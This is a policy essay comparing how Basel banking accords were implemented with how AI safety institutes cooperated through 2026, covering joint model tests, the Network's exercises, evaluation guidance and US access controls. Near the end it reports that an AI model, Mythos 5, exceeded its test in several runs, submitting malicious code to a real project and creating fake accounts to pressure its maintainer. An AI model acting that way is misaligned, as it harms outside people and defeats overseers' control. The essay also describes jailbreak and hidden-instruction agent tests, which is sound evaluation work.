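The United States and the European Union both had great influence over the accords, so it is odd that either failed to comply. In both periods, each had many institutions that could block a new rule, so this can't explain why each complied with one accord and not the other. Vague drafting is an unlikely cause, because the accords run to more than a hundred pages and several international bodies monitor their implementation.

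Quaglia attributes this to different people taking part at each stage. Regulators negotiate the standard with little involvement from politicians, and large international banks have the money and technical knowledge to influence the regulators. Negotiations on Basel II began in June 1999, but the US Congress and the European Parliament held their first hearings on it only in February 2003. That November, a House committee sent US regulators a letter asking for Congress to review Basel II before any final agreement. No law required such a review, and Congress never voted on the accord.

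The large banks had started much earlier. The Committee relied on them for technical help, and the banks persuaded it to accept their internal models. America's Community Bankers, which represented small lenders, criticised the proposals in 2001 without success.

Small banks have more influence when a country turns the standard into domestic rules, because they know their local politicians and the companies that borrow from them often take their side. Together they can delay the rule or have it rewritten. In the United States, small banks feared that Basel II would let large banks hold less capital for the same loans. Regulators then ran a trial, which suggested that the new rules would reduce required capital at the big banks by about 15% overall. This alarmed members of Congress and some of the regulators. The agencies issued a final rule in December 2007 that was compulsory only for the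 largest banks, but the financial crisis came before it was fully implemented.

Kane (2007) also attributes the repeated American delays to the different interests that regulators represent. He describes the Basel accords as a framework for endless renegotiation and says the parties to the 2004 agreement had inconsistent ideas about how it would affect each part of the banking industry. On this view, the Committee postponed the hardest arguments by agreeing on a text, and those arguments resumed when the US agencies had to write the rule.

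Basel III raised concerns in the European Union about loans to small companies. The accord added a buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets to the old minimum of 8%, for a total of 10.5%. The European law of 2013 adopted this ratio but multiplied the risk-weighted amount of many small business loans by 0.7619. A loan that would have counted as 100 now counted as 76.19, and 10.5% of 76.19 is 8.0. European banks therefore needed no more capital for these loans than before, although the law contained the new ratio.

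Quaglia's argument fits these events well, but it rests on two jurisdictions and two accords. It would also be easy to apply after the fact, because nearly every new standard hurts some domestic group, and it is hard to predict which group will be strong enough to change the rule.

*The Power of Delay* (2021) tests a related idea on a larger sample, using a new dataset on when the Committee's member states implemented each component of Basel III from 2011 to 2019. In some of these countries, companies get most of their finance from banks rather than from bond and share markets. Governments in those countries were faster to implement the components that favoured their banks and slower to implement the unfavourable ones.

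Bank lobbying could produce this pattern, but the study proposes that it could also arise without lobbying. A government whose economy depends on bank loans has its own reason to protect banks, because companies would suffer if banks lent less. The accord is a useful test because every member faced the same demands at about the same time. However, several members belong to the European Union and take most of their capital rules from the same law, so such data contain fewer independent decisions than countries.

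The finding also shows why a single compliance rate for Basel III would be misleading. A government could look diligent by implementing half the components early, even if it had only started with the half its banks wanted. Implementation of the later, unwelcome components is better evidence of whether the accord changed anything.

Lyngen notes that Sweden announced a Tier 1 requirement of 10% from 2013 and 12% from 2015, well above the Basel III minimum, while New Zealand did not intend to implement certain core parts of Basel III at all. Sweden would count as compliant, but a country that chooses to go so far past the minimum would probably have raised its requirements without Basel III.

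### What peer review added

In 2012 the Committee began checking its members' rules against Basel III through its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. It monitors whether members adopt the standards on time, whether their rules match the standards, and whether banks in different countries calculate similar results for similar assets.

The assessment of content starts with a long questionnaire in which the authority under review compares its own rules with the Basel text. A team of supervisors from other member countries checks the answers with help from the Committee's staff and discusses the differences with the authority and some of its banks. The team estimates how much each important difference changes the capital ratios of actual banks. The Committee then publishes a report with a grade for each component and an overall grade.

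| Grade | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant | The rules meet all the minimum provisions, with no material differences |
| Largely compliant | They miss only minor provisions, with limited consequences |
| Materially non-compliant | They miss key provisions, or differ in ways that could matter for financial stability or fair competition |
| Non-compliant | The member has not adopted the standard, or the differences are severe |

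The assessed authority can correct its rules before the team settles on a grade. Switzerland, China and Brazil all amended theirs during their assessments in 2013, and all three were then graded compliant. This is better evidence of an effect than most of the Basel record because the order of events is clear. The team examined a gap, and the authority closed it within months. The number of amendments is a poor measure of the programme's effect, however, because many only correct details of drafting, and one change to the definition of capital can matter more than twenty of those.

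The programme had much less effect where a member had deliberately departed from the Basel standards. In December 2014 the Committee graded the European Union's capital rules materially non-compliant overall, the lowest overall grade any member has received for such rules. One reason was an exemption for some derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on things like interest rates or currencies. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, but European law exempted contracts with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments.

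Despite the low grade, European legislators extended the reduction for small business loans to larger loans in 2019 and added a similar one for infrastructure projects. They kept the derivatives exemption when they rewrote the law in 2024. The European Parliament and the member governments had chosen these departures to protect borrowers at home, and faced no penalty for keeping them.

The United States received a better overall grade the same month, "largely compliant", but its rules on securitisations (bundles of loans that banks sell to investors) were graded "materially non-compliant". The Basel text relied on credit ratings to measure the risk of securitisations. After the crisis, Congress had forbidden US agencies to use such ratings in their rules, so the regulators could not have copied the text.

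Peer review therefore seems to work best on gaps that a regulator can close by itself and that no one in its own country is defending. Unlike IOSCO, the Basel Committee has no penalty of its own. It publishes a bad grade, and any consequences come from investors and other governments.

### The final rules in late 2026

The Committee completed Basel III in December 2017 with a package that limits how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. Its best-known part, the output floor, requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's own models give 60, the bank must use at least 72.5. At a capital ratio of 8%, this raises its required capital from 4.8 to 5.8. Members were to start applying the package in January 2022, but the Committee postponed this to January 2023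 because of the pandemic.

The United States still has no final rule. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), a 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the bank holding companies it covered. Banks campaigned hard against it, and a revised plan in 2024 reduced the estimate to 9% for the largest banks. In March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), the three US agencies rescinded the 2023 version and issued three new proposals.

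The new proposals go in the other direction for many banks. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, reports the agencies' estimates. Tier 1 requirements would fall by 4.3% for the banking subsidiaries of large regional groups, and by 7.1% for banks with assets under $100 billion. The largest banks would calculate their risk-weighted assets by one method instead of the current two, and would have five years to adjust. The threshold for applying the market-risk rules would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion of trading assets and liabilities.

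The 16% increase and the 7% decrease cover different groups of banks, so they aren't directly comparable. But each plan was supposed to implement the same international standard. The Basel text evidently left US regulators a great deal of freedom, and changes in agency leadership and in how hard banks lobbied probably affected the proposals more than the accord did.

Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, that the agencies' proposal also set no deadline, which made it harder for banks' risk teams to get money for the work. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year. The Fed has scheduled the vote for 10 December 2026.

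The American delay led some other members to delay too, though only in part. Most of the package has applied in the European Union since January 2025, but the European Commission twice postponed the rules on market risk (the risk of losses on assets that banks trade), first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. Both times it cited the need for fair competition with banks in countries that had not yet acted, above all the United States. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority announced in January 2025 that it would postpone the whole package by a year, to January 2027, and gave uncertainty about American timing as a reason. In February 2025, Canada's regulator stopped raising its output floor because it was uncertain when other countries would act.

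Regulators gave these reasons publicly when they made the decisions, which is better evidence than timing alone. The reasons may still have been convenient, since banks in London and Frankfurt had their own objections to the rules, and it is easier for a regulator to blame Washington than to admit it gave in to banks. The United Kingdom had also postponed the package before, partly to give banks time to prepare. But the European Commission's decision supports the official explanation, because it delayed the rules on trading, where European banks compete most directly with American ones, and let the rules on ordinary lending go ahead.

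In 1988 the United States had the largest market and wanted a common standard, so the other members gained by following it. When the United States later held back, the same coordination model implied the reverse, because the others had less to gain from matching the standard and more to lose by going first. The Committee could not compensate members that went first or penalize those that waited.

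If the Fed approves its rules on 10 December, European and British regulators will lose one reason for waiting. They may then have another, because their banks will be able to compare the new American requirements with their own and ask for the same reductions.

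## What the institutes did after signing

AI safety institutes have kept most of the promises to each other that outsiders can check, but they promised much less than bank regulators, who negotiate standards that cost their banks money. The April 2024 memorandum between the United Kingdom and the United States is the easiest to check because its public summary names specific activities.

### The UK–US promises

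The table compares each promise with the public record up to December 2026. "Done" means the institutes' actions match the promise's wording, whatever the cause.

| Promise | What followed | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An interoperable programme of work | No public sign of one | Not publicly known |
| A shared approach to evaluation | Common agent design and measures, but mostly different tests | Partly done |
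| One joint test of a public model | Test of Llama 3.1 405B, October–November 2024 | Done |
| Joint technical research | Tests of two unreleased models in 2024, security research in 2025 | Done |
| Exploring staff exchanges | A new promise of exchanges in 2025, but no announced exchange | Not publicly known |
| Sharing information | Some code and results shared, full extent unknown | Partly done |
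| Similar partnerships with other countries | The Network, and British agreements with Canada, Singapore and Australia | Done |
| Work on international standards | Network guidance on evaluation, July 2026 | Partly done |

The tests of unreleased models are the most substantial item, but the UK government's summary of the memorandum doesn't mention them. *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, by UK technology secretary Donelan, went further than the summary and described an agreement to "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". Either the full memorandum is firmer than its summary, or the announcement overstated it.

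### Joint tests of unreleased models

In late 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, report that each ran its own tests on the Anthropic model and that they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. The institutes did the same for o1. Both times they gave the company their initial findings before it released the model.

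*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, where they pursue it together. Its example of collaboration is UK–US joint testing. The work behind the two reports falls somewhere in between, since the institutes mostly worked in parallel and wrote up the results together.

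The hacking tests on o1 show how much the institutes' methods still differed. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which were private. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give the share of challenges that each model solved at least once in ten attempts:

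| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US institute, all challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK institute, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| UK institute, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

The American results suggest that o1 was ahead of earlier models, while the British results suggest that it was level or behind. The results don't contradict each other, because the institutes used different challenges, and having both is more informative than having either alone. But the institutes evidently had no common test of hacking ability eight months after promising a shared approach.

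The institutes did share a general method. Both let the model choose an action and see its result before choosing the next. They also gave the models similar tools and calculated uncertainty in the same way. Agreeing on how to score repeated attempts is useful because the choice can change the result considerably. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts. On Cybench, o1's lead over the best comparison model was 10 percentage points when one success in ten attempts was enough, but 5 points when the US institute averaged over all attempts.

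The institutes also differed in how much they published. In the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the US institute gave its results on a public set of biology questions, while the UK institute withheld its biology findings without explaining why. Publishing such findings could help someone misuse a model by showing how to draw out its dangerous knowledge. The public can't tell whether the UK institute shared these findings with the US institute.

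The partnership continued into 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the US centre's evaluations, "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute", led to concrete security improvements at both companies. OpenAI wrote that the US centre's work on the security of AI agents was already benefiting users. According to the same post, the UK institute had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May.

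A developer fixing its product because of a test is an effect at the highest of the four levels, but it is evidence only for the value of testing. To credit the memorandum, we would need to know that one institute found something it would have missed without the other's help, or that the two found it sooner by working together. Each institute dealt with the companies directly, so either might have reported the same weaknesses alone.

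More recent official statements on information sharing are too general to test. Lloyd, a UK government minister, told Parliament in a written answer (*Artificial Intelligence*, March 2026) that the UK institute works closely with foreign partners to share information on AI capabilities, and particularly closely with the country's security partners. The answer gives no examples or numbers.

### What the Network's exercises found

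The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks | Languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14 in the multilingual part |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests of five kinds | 10 |
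| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (hacking) | Two unnamed models in each part | Multi-step tasks using software tools | 9 for fraud and data leaks |

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems and got different scores. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore measured 89.9%, the United Kingdom 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs and found that they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

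The reading test had a bigger gap that debugging couldn't remove. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The United States measured 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the United Kingdom 73.3. The US team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. Nobody made a mistake, but if the three governments had agreed to investigate any model that scored above 80, only the United States would have investigated this one.

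The institutes chose maths and reading tests for the pilot to practise working together, although they knew the tests were too easy to reveal differences between good models. They met weekly for the pilot and discussed settling more of their methods before future tests.

The language exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore as the leader, while *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also credits Japan and the United Kingdom. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. On average, people judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in other languages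 were usually somewhat worse than in English, and protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) was weakest. On privacy, however, results were worse in English than in several other languages.

The institutes also compared human judgements with those of a second AI model acting as judge. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers in which the tested model gave a warning and then harmful information. The AI judge accepted these answers because of the warning. Acceptability rates in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English rates, so a test that relied only on the AI judge could be wrong by as much as the difference it was meant to measure.

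Two institutes could agree on every technical setting and still disagree about whether a model's answer was harmful. For example, Canada's Cantonese evaluators found that a prompt meant to test copyright violations used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada, so helping with the request would not have broken Canadian law.

In the agent exercise, models had to complete tasks with tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but involved a file with hidden malicious instructions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These rates reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some innocent tasks, couldn't use the tools. With 156 tasks per language, chance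 could move a 46% pass rate by about 8 points in either direction, so small differences between languages mean little.

Agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the higher pass rate may be misleading. The Canadian evaluators think agents did better in Farsi because they often couldn't carry out the instructions. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

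AI judges did even worse with agents. One judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, and the other on 23–41%. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

The hacking part of the exercise tested how much the results depended on an evaluator's choices. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two models on Cybench and on 79 easier challenges, varying one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. One model performed worse when its output was more random and the other did not, although the report's closing recommendations name the wrong model.

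Reading the transcripts revealed faults in the tests. One public challenge told the models to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Better models could have worked around many of these faults, but evaluators who looked only at the scores would have underestimated the ones being tested.

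The institutes applied some of what they learned in the next round. After the language exercise, they used two AI judges instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the human evaluators to avoid influencing them. Singapore AISI later worked with another partner on a more realistic test of data leaks during routine tasks, citing gaps it had seen in the agent exercise. That explanation is evidence that the exercise influenced the institute, though a single test doesn't show that its regular procedures changed.

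The United States is not listed as a participant in either the language or the agent exercise, though the hacking part of the agent exercise used an American version of Cybench.

### Guidance on how to test

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and discussed what they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus, including clear objectives, repeatable methods, uncertainty estimates and checks on transcripts. Several match lessons from the exercises. A careful evaluator would do these things anyway, so the members gave up little by accepting them. They didn't agree on harder questions, such as which results evaluators should keep secret.

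The United Kingdom, the Network's coordinator for 2026, led the work of turning these points into detailed guidance. The members completed it in July and presented it at a meeting in Seoul. According to AISI, the guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, elicit a model's full ability, and log and debug tests. It is mainly for outside organisations that test AI for others.

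The guidance builds on an earlier American document, NIST AI 800-2, and adds recommendations on topics such as elicitation. NIST had already published its own guidance, so the United States didn't need the Network to produce any. The Network contributed a text that ten members could accept, which may be more useful to a country with few evaluators than another government's document.

So far the guidance is a shared output, the second of the four levels. There is no public sign that any institute has changed its procedures because of it or that outside evaluators follow it. The guidance is only five months old, though, and evaluators may use it without saying so. Good evidence of use would be a test report that cites the guidance and explains what the evaluator did differently as a result.

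### The spread of Inspect

Inspect, the UK institute's software for running AI tests, is open source, so anyone can download and modify it. In the pilot, the Network used Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean testing toolkit. A month later, in its part of the o1 report, the US institute used a version of Cybench that it had rebuilt to work with Inspect's agents. In 2025, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran hacking tests that combined Inspect with a version of Cybench from the US centre.

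This is the best public evidence that an institute changed its working methods, the third level of effect. The US institute rewrote a test to use British software, and other members later used the American version.

It is less clear that the US institute adopted Inspect because of an agreement. The two governments had promised to develop shared "infrastructures" for evaluation, and Inspect fits that description. But the US institute could have downloaded it without an agreement. Such software also becomes more useful as more people write tests for it, so institutes have a reason to adopt it even if they have promised nothing. Weekly meetings with its British developers probably sped up adoption, because the developers could help with problems.

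The Network hasn't settled on a single tool. Singapore ran the language exercise and its part of the agent exercise on Moonshot. Each lead institute used the software it knew best. That is a sensible way to finish a project on time, but it makes the results harder to combine.

### Staff exchanges and the Canadian renewal

Governments have promised staff exchanges between safety institutes repeatedly since 2024, in varying terms.

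| Date | Partners | Wording on exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | UK and US | "explore personnel exchanges" |
| May 2024 | UK and Canada | "put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments" |
| September 2025 | UK and US | "exchanging talent between the Institutes" |
| May 2026 | UK and Australia | "open the door to staff exchanges" |
| October 2026 | UK and Canada | "exploring staff exchanges" |

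There is no public sign that any such exchange took place. The September 2025 wording comes from a broader technology agreement, the White House's memorandum of understanding with the United Kingdom. It is firmer than the 2024 promise to explore exchanges, but it gives no number or date. The UK government chose weaker wording again for its memorandum with Australia.

The UK's partnership with Canada is the most revealing case because its wording became weaker over time. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) listed "a new secondments initiative", shared priority access to a British computing facility, and a joint research programme on systemic AI safety. Another UK government announcement with the same title added that the two countries would share computing resources. When the governments renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, they were only "exploring"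 exchanges. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) doesn't mention shared computing or the systemic safety programme.

The simplest explanation is that the secondments either never started or didn't last. Canada was still setting up its institute in May 2024, so it had no staff to send when the governments promised exchanges. Some staff may have moved without public notice, and the governments may now be considering a larger scheme, or more cautious lawyers may have drafted the renewal. But a government that had run a successful exchange for two years would normally mention it when announcing more exchanges.

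The renewal also includes a promise to start "regular exchanges" of information on AI capabilities, risks and testing methods, which suggests that the existing exchanges were irregular or informal. The two institutes did cooperate through the Network's projects, which had tasks and deadlines. Both took part in the language and agent exercises, and Canada contributed the Farsi and Cantonese work. But there is little public evidence that they carried out their separate bilateral promises on staff.

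Neither government seems to have faced consequences for this. If the exchanges failed because neither side arranged them, neither had cheated the other, so concerns about reputation and reciprocity gave them little reason to object. They could renew the promise in weaker terms.

The new version is more specific about sensitive reports, which the governments intend to share through Five Eyes channels. The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, had secure ways to exchange secrets long before the AI partnership. Using these channels could remove a practical obstacle to sharing serious findings, but it would also make the sharing even harder for outsiders to confirm.

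### What would have happened anyway

The next table places the results on the four levels. It also gives a judgement of what the institutes would have done without the agreements, though nobody can verify that judgement directly.

| Result | Highest level with public evidence | Probable result without an agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 pilot | A shared output | Separate tests, without the comparison of code |
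| Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | A shared output | Separate tests and perhaps informal discussion |
| Language and agent exercises | A shared output, with signs of changed practice in Singapore | Smaller projects in fewer languages |
| American use of Inspect | Changed practice | Probably the same, perhaps later |
| July 2026 guidance | A shared output | National guidance, but no common text |
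| Security work with developers in 2025 | A developer decides differently | Many of the same fixes |
| UK–Canada partnership | An activity, mainly through the Network | Much the same |
| Staff exchanges | None | The same |

The case that the agreements changed what the institutes did is strongest for the language and agent exercises. Singapore had few obvious ways to find native speakers of Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili who also understood AI testing. Through the Network, it could turn to government offices that had already said they wanted to do this kind of work. Kenya, whose office had fewer resources than the British or American ones, wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. Singapore could have approached each government separately, but that would have taken longer and some might have refused.

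This effect comes more directly from the Network as an organisation, with its meetings, contacts and coordinator, than from the signed texts. The texts were vague and did not require anyone to test models in Telugu, and a government could join an exercise without having signed the Seoul Statement. The texts may have helped institute staff persuade their ministries to pay for travel and translation, but those discussions are not public.

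The UK–US tests are harder to credit to an agreement. Each institute had the staff and a reason to test the models anyway. Their memorandum may have made it easier to compare draft findings, which could have changed the published conclusions. To judge how much the comparison changed them, we would need to see the drafts from before and after each side commented.

The institutes already had good reasons to cooperate, so we should expect agreements to affect how they organised joint work more than whether they did it. The record fits this expectation. The institutes debugged each other's tests and divided up languages, which saved effort and improved the results. There is no public case in which a promise led an institute to give its partners something it would rather have kept.

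### The Network and the financial agreements

The securities regulators' memorandum and the Basel Committee show how much more a group of agencies can build around a nonbinding text.

| Feature | Securities memorandum | Basel Committee | AI institutes' Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defined duties | Supply named kinds of evidence on request | Write numerical standards into domestic rules | Broad aims, no specific duty to the others |
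| Entry checks | Experts review an applicant's legal powers | No such check; assessment comes after members adopt rules | No published check of powers or skills |
| Peer review | A monitoring group assesses signatories | Other members grade each country's rules | Members compare methods in exercises, with no grades |
| Published records | Total number of requests | Detailed reports and grades | Detailed test reports, but no record of what members requested or refused |
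| Cost of staying out | Lost votes and committee seats, sometimes lost business | Possible distrust from investors and pressure from large markets | Missing out on shared work |

The lack of defined duties matters most, because the other features depend on having them. A Basel review team can compare a country's rules with a detailed standard, but a team reviewing a safety institute could compare its conduct only with broad intentions. The United States could miss two exercises and still be a member in good standing, since no member had promised to take part.

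In an informal peer review during the pilot, three institutes examined each other's code, found a fault and corrected a score within weeks. Several countries similarly amended their bank rules while a Basel team was examining them. In both cases, the faults were technical and nobody wanted to defend them. The Network has never publicly reviewed a question in which a member had a strong stake, such as whether an institute withheld a finding to protect a domestic company.

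If the Network had made legal powers a condition of entry in 2024, as the securities memorandum does, it might have encouraged new laws. But it would probably have had very few members, because most safety institutes can't demand a company's models.

The Network does better than the securities regulators at publishing its work. Readers of the exercise reports can see individual scores, examples of disagreement and mistakes in the tests. But the institutes chose work that was safe to publish, with public models and often public tests, so we can infer little from their openness about how they handle secrets.

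### What the institutes should share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the two institutes to decide what to give the rest of the Network. If sharing a piece of information would help build trust, agreement or skills, the institute asks two further questions. Is the information sensitive or proprietary, meaning that a company has a commercial interest in keeping it private? And could it help someone build more dangerous AI, or harm national security, if it leaked? The answers sort information into three groups:

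- Share by default: testing standards and software, standards for managing risk, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons on running an institute.
- Decide case by case: early research, detailed testing methods, forecasts, and test results that an institute shares after a model's release.
- Keep from the wider Network: results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' technical secrets, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies. An institute might still share some of these with a trusted partner.

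The institutes' public behaviour is close to this proposal. They share software and general methods widely, while the UK and US institutes worked on unreleased models as a pair. Thurnherr worries mainly that sharing more could lead to leaks, and that companies might stop cooperating if an institute passed on their secrets.

The drawback is that institutes would share the least sensitive information most freely. A better definition of an incident is of some use to a partner, but the partner may urgently need to know that a model already on sale in its country can help an amateur attack a power grid. Under the proposal, institutes would decide case by case whether to share that finding, even after the model's release. This caution is reasonable for the technical details, which could be dangerous, but harder to justify for a short warning that omits them.

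In a post accompanying the July 2026 guidance, Canada's institute suggested a similar division. According to AISI's summary, evaluators should disclose the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive material, such as biological or cyber datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. The Network could turn this into a duty that members can check. For example, one member could ask another whether it had found a serious risk in a named, publicly available model, and the other would have to answer or explain its refusal within a fixed time. Securities regulators already accept a similar rule for refusals in their enhanced memorandum.

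Thurnherr also warns that institutes that share work to avoid all duplication may end up relying on the same methods and making the same mistakes. The pilot supports this. The institutes noticed that Singapore's maths score was low only because two others had run the test themselves. If the three had divided the benchmarks between them to save time, Singapore might have published 89.9% and nobody would have had a reason to question it.

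## What happened when US policy turned

When the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on their memorandum in April 2024, both governments wanted to test new AI models, so they had reason to cooperate even without an agreement. In January 2025, Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president with a different view of AI safety, while the memorandum stayed the same. The period since then is a better test of whether the memorandum influenced what the two governments did. The hardest test came in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from the UK institute.

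### A new mission for the US institute

The new administration began by removing Biden-era rules requiring safety reviews of the most advanced models, according to Semafor. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US institute and narrowed its mission. It would test models for demonstrable risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and assess the AI systems of rival countries. It would also guard American companies against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

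The new US administration kept much of the cooperation, although a government with these priorities could easily have dropped its predecessor's agreements. The United States was still a member of the Network in July 2026. The British and American institutes kept working together on security at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and the two governments signed their broader technology agreement that September.

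The US institute did not take part in the Network's exercises on languages or AI agents. Trump's election may not explain both absences. The language exercise dates from February 2025, a month after he took office, so its planning probably began under Biden.

The work that continued fits the new mission closely, since hacking and biological weapons are matters of national security. Few people in Washington would have seen a security interest in whether a model refuses harmful requests in Telugu. But a staff shortage could have produced the same pattern, because a very small institute has to drop the work it needs least.

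The memorandum may still have helped keep the work going, because officials who already have foreign contacts and a signed text can often carry on until somebody tells them to stop. But once the Trump administration signed its own agreement with the United Kingdom, the earlier memorandum was no longer needed to explain why the work continued. Joint work that the new administration disliked but continued anyway would be better evidence that the memorandum mattered, but there is no known example.

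Outsiders have had even less information since the summer of 2026. The US institute has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The institute may still be doing joint work with the British that outsiders can't see.

### How the White House took control of access

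The administration's hands-off approach to AI companies did not last. In May 2026 the US institute announced testing agreements with more developers. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) described the move as a sharp change of course.

In June the government intervened more directly by restricting the export of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. It lifted the restrictions after a few weeks, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

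Two weeks after that directive, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved. OpenAI planned a limited release, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model", as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports. That month, Trump had also signed an executive order to create a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order said the process would not become a licensing regime. But according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet.

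By July the White House also wanted a say in who received models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen which organisations got early access to their most capable cybersecurity models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that these lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". However, CNBC's two sources described something closer to an order.

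On 4 August officials met technology leaders to finalise a security review for new models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review would cover only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control. Tucker (2026) reported that week in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process remained confidential.

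These changes affected the UK institute because it relies on developers' goodwill for access. By August, goodwill was no longer enough, because a company that wanted British testing also had to consider what the White House would think. The memorandum covers what the two institutes intend to do together, but control over access had moved to officials above them.

### Which models the UK institute missed

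At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first model the company had released without giving it to the UK institute beforehand.

Anthropic gave no reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The company may have withheld the model because it resented the institute's recent findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 British test runs, the earlier Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure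 the maintainer into accepting it.

But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't have Mythos 5.1 either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA had only just started testing Mythos 5, so it had had little time to embarrass Anthropic. The company also said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners "as quickly as possible". Government limits therefore seem a better explanation than resentment.

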